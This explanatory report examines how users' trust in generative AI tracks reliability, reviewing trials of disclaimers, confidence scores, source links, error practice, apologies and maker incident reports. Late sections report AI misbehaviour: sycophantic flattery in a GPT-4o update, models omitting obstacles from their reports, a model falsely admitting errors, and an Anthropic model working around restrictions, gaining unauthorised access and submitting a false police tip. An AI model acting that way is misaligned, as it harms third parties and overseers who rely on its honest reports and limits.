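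What people say about trust has some relation to what they do. *Fostering Developers' Trust in AI*, by Google researchers, reports that developers who trust generative AI use it more. Stack Overflow found favourable views among 71% of daily users, compared with 62% of all respondents in 2026. These correlations do not show whether trust leads to use or use builds trust, and they do not measure whether people check the tools' answers. In the experiment with the adviser that was always wrong, most people followed its advice even though they rated it as unreliable. Trust may therefore be a better predictor of who uses a tool than of who accepts a particular answer.

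For developers, checking and careful choice of tasks fit the evidence better than pressure does, but neither explanation shows that they check enough. In the laboratory study of coding agents described earlier, nearly all the programmers ran extra checks but still missed most of the hidden faults.

### What people cannot report accurately

Users who have never encountered an error will give the same survey answer as users who have missed dozens. One participant in the hallucination study had not noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected by them. Likewise, if fewer developers complained next year about code that is "almost right", the tools might have improved, or developers might be checking less and finding fewer faults.

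People may also overstate how much they check. Some participants in the hallucination study said they always verified a chatbot's output, then admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of summaries as something to verify. They may also have said "always" because it seemed the respectable answer to give a university asking about hallucinations. The paper cites another 2025 survey, by the accounting firm EY, in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly checked AI-generated content.

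Data on behaviour can help correct what people report about their trust. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw an AI summary above their search results clicked on links to other websites less often than people who saw no summary. Some of those who did not click may not have needed more information, but they did not use the links to check the summary.

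People can misjudge even simple facts about their own work. Dubach describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks. They took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools they used are now out of date, but the trial is a good reason not to take people's estimates of their own checking at face value.

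Surveys also mix up what people have experienced with what they have heard. A lawyer who says she has lost trust in AI may have found an invented case in her own draft, or read about somebody else's. A researcher could separate the two by asking the lawyer about the last error she found herself, how she discovered it and what she did with the next output. Even then, her answers would cover only errors she had noticed. Comparing people's answers with their chat logs, as suggested in the hallucination study, could show whether someone who says she became more careful started asking for sources or questioning answers. Somebody would still have to check the outputs to find the errors she missed.

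## Trials of warnings, uncertainty signals and practice with errors

Users miss many failures, so makers and employers can try telling them where a tool might be wrong. General warnings mostly change what people say about a tool. Signals attached to a particular answer do more to change which answers people accept, but some signals lead people to accept more wrong answers. Practice with errors has produced some of the largest improvements, though mainly in simulators and only for the kind of error people practised on.

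### What a disclosure has to achieve

A disclosure helps users tell right outputs from wrong ones if it reduces their acceptance of wrong outputs more than their acceptance of right ones. If both fall equally, the disclosure has only made users more cautious.

More caution can still be worthwhile, but it quickly becomes expensive when errors are rare. Suppose a disclosure lowers the share of wrong outputs that people accept by a, and the share of right outputs that they accept by b. It is worth having when

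p × a × L > (1 − p) × b × R

where p is the chance that an output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one and R is the cost of rejecting a right one. The paralegal's assistant errs once in 200 summaries, so if both shares fall by one percentage point, she rejects 199 more right summaries for every extra wrong one she rejects. Most experiments make about half the answers wrong. This is an efficient way to measure a and b, but it hides the cost of rejecting right answers.

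Researchers also measure different outcomes. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a review that separates scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or needs checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A warning can make people more sceptical without making them check anything or changing what they decide.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

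Suppose the paralegal's firm adds a detector that flags doubtful summaries. Of 2,000 summaries, 10 are wrong. The detector flags 200, including 7 of the wrong ones, so only 3.5% of the flagged summaries are wrong. The other 3 wrong summaries are among the 1,800 it doesn't flag.

The detector is useful because a flagged summary is seven times as likely to be wrong as the average one, and only one in 600 unflagged summaries is wrong. But the paralegal gets about one flag a day, and nearly all are false. There is a 49% chance that her first 20 flags, about four weeks' worth, are all false. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. If she stops looking at flagged summaries, she loses the benefit of the 7 true flags.

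As the tool makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags are false. If the tool errs once in 2,000 summaries and the detector works as well as before, only about 1 flag in 280 marks a real error.

The paralegal may also, with good reason, trust unflagged summaries more. As calculated earlier, reading a contract in full is worthwhile only if its summary has at least a 1 in 450 chance of being wrong. Unflagged summaries fall below that, so she should now read only the flagged contracts in full. With the costs used before (£40 for a reading that catches nine errors in ten, and £20,000 for a missed error), this lowers the total cost for 2,000 contracts from £100,000 to £82,000. The firm saves £72,000 in reading time, but 3.7 errors get through on average instead of 1, which costs its clients another £54,000.

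### Trials that count right and wrong answers separately

Four experiments report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with an AI that expressed doubt in words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people medical questions and showed the AI's uncertainty in three ways. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and varied whether the answers came with explanations and links to sources. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other measures among 400 people.

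| Disclosure | Right answers accepted, without and with it | Wrong answers accepted, without and with it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 89%, 90% | 67%, 52% | *I’m Not Sure, But…* |
| One uncertainty score per answer | 83%, 77% | 52%, 55% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| A score for each reasoning step | 83%, 82% | 52%, 52% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 83%, 89% | 52%, 57% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
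| Highlighting of uncertain words | 66%, 52% | 56%, 38% | Bo and colleagues, logic questions |
| Disclaimer after each answer | 66%, 71% | 56%, 44% | Bo and colleagues, logic questions |
| Links to sources, no explanation | 67%, 73% | 78%, 68% | Kim and colleagues |
| Links to sources, with an explanation | 78%, 80% | 83%, 77% | Kim and colleagues |

The figures from Bo and colleagues measure how often people switched to advice that contradicted their first answer, while the other figures measure how often a person's final answer matched the AI's.

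The two trials of highlighting show why both columns matter. In the logic questions, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 18 percentage points and of right answers by 14. If it had the same effect on the paralegal's 2,000 summaries, she would reject about 279 more right ones and accept 1.8 fewer wrong ones. Highlighting would then be worthwhile for contracts, where a missed error costs 500 times as much as an unnecessary reading, but not for routine letters, where it costs 50 times as much.

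### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer that appears under every answer cannot show which ones are wrong, so it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it makes them think harder or check.

Bo and colleagues ended each piece of advice with a disclaimer telling users to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Participants had already answered each question alone, and the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so any benefit had to come from more careful thought. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed.

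That result is fragile. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio with the control group's, across three measures, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and only this one was significant. About one in 20 such comparisons would be significant by chance. When participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio.

The experiment also took only about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time as users learn to ignore it. They suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users.

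Stronger wording changes people's opinions more than their decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, and some saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's performance very slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. Measuring only trust would have overstated the warnings' usefulness.

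*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can even create overconfidence. Its evidence is weak, because the study relied on ratings by 52 mostly young and highly educated people and did not measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer.

### Accuracy rates and confidence scores

A single accuracy rate for all outputs has the same limitation as a disclaimer. From "wrong once in 200 summaries", the paralegal can judge how much to check overall, but not which summaries to check. Separate rates for each kind of document would help her choose. Suppose the assistant errs once in 20 documents full of tables and once in 2,000 plain letters, and an error in either would cost £20,000. With only the average rate, she would read both kinds in full, but with separate rates she would know to read only the documents full of tables in full.

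Even an accurate error rate may not influence a user for long. In the repeated gambling games described earlier, people who knew the odds still gradually came to rely more on recent outcomes.

A confidence score can vary from answer to answer, but people interpret it differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about a score such as 85%. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". She would check less than someone who took 85% to mean a 15% chance of error.

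The same researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or clearly wrong. The wrong drug answer, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants who saw a confidence signal got a high or low one at random, whether or not the answer was right.

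On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so the uninformative signal affected their judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no signal.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer had been wrong and rose by 0.45 if it had been right. The type of signal no longer mattered. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell only slightly less after a low-confidence signal (0.41 points) than after a high-confidence one (0.57). The participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people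 would learn to use an accurate signal.

Villavicencio and colleagues measured users' decisions and found that when each answer came with a single confidence score, people accepted slightly fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones, though both differences could be due to chance. The model produced these scores itself. Such scores are often too high when the model is wrong, and users who follow inaccurate scores will do no better than users who ignore them.

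### Doubt expressed in words

Small differences in wording have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Reliance was higher for "fairly sure" than for "pretty sure", although "fairly sure" doesn't clearly express more confidence.

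Expressions of doubt have less effect when a full answer follows them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, the AI gave a paragraph with links and began some of its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". People still agreed with 73% of those answers. But the group that saw these phrases got 73% of the questions right overall, compared with 64% for the group that saw the same answers without them.

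As the table shows, the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. But the averages make the hedging look better targeted at wrong answers than it was. Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". That group accepted 83% of right answers with such a phrase and 95% without one, compared with 52% and 67% of wrong answers. Acceptance fell by 12 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones, so these phrases mainly made people more cautious. The first-person phrases did better, lowering acceptance by about 3 or 4 points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones.

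The experiment also found no sign that hedging some answers made people trust errors in the unhedged ones more. People who saw the impersonal phrases accepted 67% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. Those who saw the first-person phrases accepted 56%. Occasional doubt may have made them warier of every answer. That could change after weeks in which nearly every unhedged answer turned out to be right.

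When the AI was wrong, people who saw the first-person expressions of uncertainty still did worse than people who answered the same questions without AI, getting 48% right compared with 65%. They were also less inclined to use the system again, which gives its maker a commercial reason to avoid the wording that helped most. The AI's answers came from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, and current models may differ in how often they express doubt and how often that doubt is justified.

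### Highlighted words and reasoning steps

Highlighting is meant to show users which part of an answer to check. The usual method colours words to which the model gave a low probability. This measures uncertainty about the next word, which can differ from uncertainty about a fact. For example, a model might split its probability between "notice must be given" and "notice is required", which mean the same thing, and then give a very high probability to the wrong number of days.

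This may help explain why the two trials of highlighting disagree. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting made people follow less of both the right and the wrong advice, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In Villavicencio and colleagues' trial, overall agreement with the AI rose significantly, by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. Perhaps readers assumed that words without highlighting had been confirmed. The tasks also differed, because Bo and colleagues asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas those answering medical questions mostly had no answer of their own.

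Some participants in the medical experiment instead saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score for each. The diagram made them check less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They opened links for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

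If so, it did not make them better judges, because they accepted wrong answers just as often. But they did not do noticeably worse by checking less, because the questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported carefully verifying the answers and being very confident in them, but got half of them wrong. Counting clicks would have shown that the diagram reduced checking, but not that much of the lost checking had been ineffective.

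### Sources, contradictions and verification buttons

Links to sources gave the most consistent results in the table. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers and slightly increased acceptance of right ones, with or without an explanation. Unlike a confidence score, a source gives the user some evidence to compare with the answer.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues was close to a best case for source links, because all the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with.

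Explanations without sources raised users' acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78%, but also of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. When the explanation contradicted itself, people accepted 70% of wrong answers, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One such wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

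Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. The result still fits the earlier finding that most people notice a contradiction when asked to look for errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight inconsistencies. A summariser might do this by producing two summaries and marking where they differ, although it would miss any error that appeared in both.

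A tool can also offer to check its own answer. In the experiment reported by McVerry, in which a health assistant gave false information, some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical, but clicking the button did. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it, though they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Every answer was false, so the experiment cannot show whether the button would also have made people doubt true answers.

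Features meant to improve answers can make people check them less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock, with an AI assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group spent less time reviewing its recommendations than the other half and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher than the other group's.

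### Two weeks with gig drivers

Nearly all these trials lasted less than an hour, but in *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) followed 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps as they used a scheduling tool on seven days over two weeks. The tool, which was not generative AI, used past earnings to recommend working hours and predict what a driver would make. Some drivers saw a single estimate, and others saw a range from pessimistic to optimistic.

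Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it more than those who saw a single weekly estimate (4.2 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale). During the trial, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and by the end it had disappeared. If the experiment had stopped after the first screen, as many do, ranges would have looked like a reliable way to raise trust.

Another group saw ranges with more cautious wording, which gave the average earnings of "a driver following this schedule" instead of what "you will earn". This group reported the lowest trust during the trial, yet relied on the tool significantly more than those who saw a single weekly estimate. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as relying on it if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey, so the measure partly reflects who stayed in the study. Only 33 of the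 51 drivers finished, and each group started with only about a dozen.

An earnings estimate is rarely simply right or wrong, so this trial cannot show whether uncertainty displays helped drivers reject bad advice. It does suggest that showing people an honest range can disappoint them. One driver lost trust partly because he found it hard to believe that anyone could earn as little as the pessimistic figures.

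### Practice with errors

Practice can expose people to as many errors in an hour as they might otherwise meet in months. The paralegal would need about 1,000 summaries, or 100 working days, to meet five real errors. A trainer could give her 20 summaries, five of them wrong, and show her what she missed.

The best evidence for this comes from the study of a simulated life-support system described earlier. Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training were much better at catching a new miss than those who had only heard a warning.

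But students who had practised with missed faults were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. A trainer would therefore have to include each important kind of error. For the paralegal, that means omitted clauses as well as wrong dates, and summaries that are each accurate but misleading together. She would still miss new kinds of error, which an update to the model could introduce.

The life-support experiments also counted how many failures people caught but not how many correct diagnoses they wrongly rejected, so they provide only half of the evidence needed to judge a disclosure.

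In the laboratory study of coding agents, programmers fixed more hidden faults after learning how they had done on earlier tasks, so the benefits of practice may carry over to generative AI. But the study had no group that continued without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

Practice can also lead users to overestimate the error rate. Suppose the paralegal's starting belief and her experience so far together amount to one error in 60 summaries. If she treats the practice set as ordinary experience, her estimate of the failure rate would jump from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 13, when the true rate is 1 in 200. A trainer should tell her that errors are much more common in the practice set than at work, though she may still go by what she has seen.

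### Planting errors in real work

Airport security staff look for threats that are even rarer than bad summaries. To keep them alert, many airports use software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. This makes targets more common and lets managers measure how many threats each screener catches. The medical labelling platform described earlier used a similar method, and people missed fewer rare cancerous cells when more of the test images showed cancer.

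A law firm could do the same by altering one summary in 50. The paralegal would see a planted error about once a week and a real one about once a month, so 2.5% of her summaries would contain an error instead of 0.5%. The software would reveal each planted error as soon as she approved or corrected the summary, before anyone else could use it.

Planted errors would also help the firm estimate how many real errors she misses, which it can't do with a survey or a usage log. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose the firm plants 48 errors in a year and she catches 24, or half. If she also catches 6 real errors, and these are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 12 real errors and she missed about 6.

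Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of planted mistake on 21 people. Six noticed a recommendation that broke one of their stated requirements, but only one noticed a recommendation that contradicted its source. A firm that planted only the easier kind would greatly overestimate how many real errors its staff catch. It could reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors found in earlier summaries.

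Planting errors also has drawbacks. The paralegal has to spend time on deliberate mistakes, and a software fault could send one to a client. She may also start to assume that any odd result is a test, and so learn less about the tool. The firm would have to show her which errors it had planted, or she would blame the assistant for them.

Planting errors also raises the question of consent. Staff should know that the firm does this and what happens to the results, but not when the errors will appear. If managers use the results to discipline people, staff have a reason to resent the scheme and to read every summary slowly, including those not worth checking.

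The method suits work in which somebody approves an output before it has any effect. A firm could show a developer a bad command if the software blocked it from running, much as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts. That test did not measure whether seeing a dangerous command made people more careful later. The method is much less suitable for a public chatbot, because its maker cannot tell when a user has finished with an answer, and someone who reads a deliberately wrong drug dose might act on it before the correction appears.

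## What is said after a failure: apologies, explanations and incident reports

After a failure, a tool can apologise or explain what went wrong, and its maker can publish a report. Researchers call attempts to win back trust "trust repair", and in most of their experiments they judge a repair by how far trust recovers. But users need calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the tool is. If the tool is no more reliable than before, a full recovery may leave them trusting it too much.

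### Restoring trust and making it accurate

Suppose the paralegal finds a wrong notice period and tells the assistant. It could apologize and promise to be more careful, or explain that the notice clause was in a scanned annex it couldn't read. Either reply might restore her trust, but only the explanation helps her work out where to look for other errors.

If 100 of the 2,000 contracts have scanned annexes and account for 8 of the 10 wrong summaries, then 8% of those summaries are wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. By the rule for checking, she should then read the 100 contracts in full and rely on the other 1,900 summaries, whereas the apology gives her no reason to change what she reads. At the costs used earlier, this change cuts her reading costs from £80,000 to £4,000 and raises the expected loss from missed errors from £20,000 to £56,000, so the total falls by £40,000.

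The explanation also has to be true. A language model's account of its own mistake is itself generated text, so it may not describe the real cause. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that Jason Lemkin's data could not be restored.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the robot's messages to repair trust differ greatly in content. After a wrong delivery, the robot might explain that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If that is true, earlier deliveries need checking and later ones probably don't. The robot might instead apologise and promise that the mistake won't happen again, which gives the user nothing to check.

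### Failures of competence and of integrity

Researchers distinguish failures of competence, in which someone tries to do a job and can't, from failures of integrity, in which someone is dishonest or breaks a moral rule. A wrong notice period looks like a failure of competence, while an agent hiding a mistake looks more like a failure of integrity, whether or not a model can be dishonest in the way a person can. Failures of integrity are harder to repair with words, because they give the user a reason to doubt the apology too.

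*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with robots. Sebo and colleagues found that an apology can help restore trust when people blame a robot's error on a lack of competence. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures, and none fully restored trust in the robot's integrity. In a study by Bai and Chen, trust recovered best when the robot blamed an outside cause and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. A maker that cared only about restoring trust would therefore have a reason to blame an outside cause, even if that explanation was false.

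In their own experiment on integrity, Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate and rate their trust in it from 1 to 10 at nine points. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others read that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both groups, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

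| | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |
| Without one | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Players who got no explanation still regained about half of the lost trust, presumably because the robot went back to helping them.

The explanation's benefit looks smaller on a longer questionnaire. Scores on it fell by 5.8 points between the start and end of the experiment with the explanation, and by 6.4 points without it. Only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops were almost the same size.

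In this case the players had good reason to trust the robot again, because it really was helping someone and had made no mistake. But they couldn't see the evacuation, so a false explanation might have restored their trust just as well.

### An apology without new evidence

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a robot's apology for failed work. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building blocks in one task and counted bricks in another. In each task, the robot succeeded once and failed once. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

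In the fetching task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, so students regained 44% of the lost trust. In the counting task, they regained 38%. Their ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered more than their ratings of its competence.

Every student received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without it. Players in the firefighting game regained about half their lost trust without an explanation, although they had seen the robot do more work by then.

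The apology may have made the students' trust less accurate, judging by the Bayesian learner described earlier. Before the fetching task, students rated their trust at 65.3, and one success raised it to 76.5. A learner whose trust rose that much after one success must have started with a weak belief, worth only about two earlier observations. One failure would then lower her trust to 58. The students' actual rating was 57.0, so they reacted to the failure about as much as the evidence justified. The apology then raised their trust by almost nine points, although the robot had done no further work. This comparison is rough, as it was for the spacecraft students' ratings.

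Naderi and colleagues also asked students whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The share who said yes fell from 90% after the first failure to 63% after the second. These answers are a closer measure of reliance than a trust rating, but they are still stated intentions. Some of the students who were most pessimistic about robots said that, on a construction site, an apology was worth less than immediate action.

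Showing people that a system has improved seems to work better than apologising. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites research in which showing improvement raised trust above its starting level. Such a rise can be justified, because the user has new evidence about how the system performs.

### Corrections and apologies from chatbots

In Sen and Lee's own experiment, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

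All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. The gap in expertise ratings was about as large.

Sen and Lee's experiment shows that self-correction was better for Drew's credibility than outside correction. They conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging that credibility, but the experiment can't rule out damage, because participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end and there was no group in which Drew made no error.

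Some extra trust in a chatbot that corrects itself is reasonable, because it has shown it can catch a mistake. One participant said the correction had "reinforced" their trust in Drew to give accurate information. But the researchers had scripted the correction, and a real chatbot that corrects one error may leave others uncorrected. The result gives chatbot makers a commercial reason to prefer self-correction, even when a notice on a web page would reach more of the people who saw the error.

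Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three kinds of apology: a plain "I'm sorry", an empathic one that focused on the harm, and an explanation of what went wrong. The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, and chose between pairs of apologies. They generally preferred explanations, but favoured the empathic apology when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption about careers. They had no clear preference when it had invented a citation.

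In every conversation, the chatbot fixed an error that Alice had already noticed. A real user who finds one invented citation needs to know whether the other citations exist, and none of the three styles is designed to provide that information.

Teaching chatbots to apologise well could also lead them to apologise for correct answers. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) instructed a model to identify its error, reassure the user and continue. AI graders scored its replies at 76.7%, compared with 48.9% for the same model without the instructions. However, the researchers sent the same objection, "I don't think that is right", whether or not the answer contained an error, so a model can score well by admitting to a mistake it never made. The test also involved no human users, so it did not measure user trust.

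| Experiment | What followed the failure | Comparison group without it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Explanation of a refusal | Yes | Trust ratings |
| Naderi and colleagues | Apology and sad face | No | Trust ratings and willingness to try again |
| Sen and Lee | Correction from one of three sources | No | Credibility ratings and belief in the false claim |
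| Ashktorab and colleagues | One of three apologies | No | Which apology people preferred |

None of these four experiments measured how much people checked the next output. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues that measured behaviour by counting how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. The timing of the repair message affected how many followed the robot. The spacecraft simulation showed that ratings can't replace such measures of behaviour.

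### When an agent reports its own failure

Most apologies come after the user has found the error. An agent can do more good by reporting a problem the user doesn't know about. If the paralegal's assistant adds "I could not open Annex B, so this summary leaves it out", she learns about an omission she would probably have missed. The message gives her some of the feedback on the summary's accuracy that she would otherwise get only by reading the contract, and she knows to read Annex B herself.

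A report of a blocked step can be much more accurate than a general expression of doubt. Ordinary software can record whether a file opened, whereas deciding whether a sentence in a summary is right takes judgement. Reports of blocked steps should therefore cause far fewer false alarms than the detector described earlier.

Models don't always report the obstacles they encounter. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, but other products that use the models may not include them.

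A tool that reports fewer obstacles can look more reliable. Suppose an assistant summarizes contracts, and 20 of every 1,000 have an attachment it can't open. The old version reports 18 of these and leaves 2 unreported, but after an update it reports only 10. The paralegal sees fewer reported problems and may decide that the assistant has improved, even though the number of summaries that are incomplete without her knowing has risen from 2 to 10.

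A firm can rely less on the model by having separate software list files that failed to open and commands that returned errors. That list would not include a clause that the model read but left out.

### Two makers' reports

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

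OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

The second account gives a probable cause. Several changes in training had each looked useful but may have encouraged sycophancy in combination. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but people in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it.

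OpenAI did not say how often the model had given bad advice or suggest what users should reconsider. The dates in its post were probably the most useful detail for users. Someone who had decided to leave a job after talking to ChatGPT on 26 April could reread the conversation more sceptically, but only if she saw the post. A notice inside conversations from those days would have reached more of the people affected.

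The company also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe known limitations when announcing later updates.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of action, including running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

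In the best-known case, an AI model sent the police a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms.

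Instructions for an agent are safer when they list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden actions protects only against what its author thought of.

Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For the police tip, it wrote that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. This explanation presents the tip as a failure of competence rather than integrity. It is plausible, but the police still received a false statement.

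The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The company told the police roughly nine days later.

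Most people will learn about such a report from the press, so the table compares OpenAI's second account with what Bot Mutiny and Fortune reported from Anthropic's account.

| | OpenAI on the GPT-4o update | Press accounts of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several training changes in combination | "Persistence"; for the police tip, example content that the model submitted |
| Frequency | Not given | Not given |
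| Affected uses | Conversations with the updated model, especially emotional or personal ones | Tests and internal work on live websites |
| What users should check | Not given | Not given |

The lack of advice matters less for Anthropic's customers than for the members of the public who had used the sycophantic model. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data, so its customers probably had no past work to recheck.

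### Why an incident needs a rate

Users can learn very little about how often a failure happens from a report that it happened once. If a maker searches 481 million records of its model's work for a bad action that occurs once in a million records, it should find about 481 cases. If the action occurs once in 100 million records, the maker should find about five, with a 99% chance of finding at least one. Knowing only that the action has happened therefore barely helps a user tell apart two tools whose failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

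News of a failure may alarm a user, since people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them. She can learn from an incident that a kind of failure is possible, especially if she had never considered it, but she can't judge from the incident alone how much checking the risk justifies.

Some reports give numbers, but the failure rate depends heavily on what the maker counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, among 481 million records, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. That is about 1 in 120 million. But the search was deliberately broad, and many of those records may have come from work in which such access was impossible. The company had found three of the four cases in an earlier search of about 141,000 records from security tests in which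 it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

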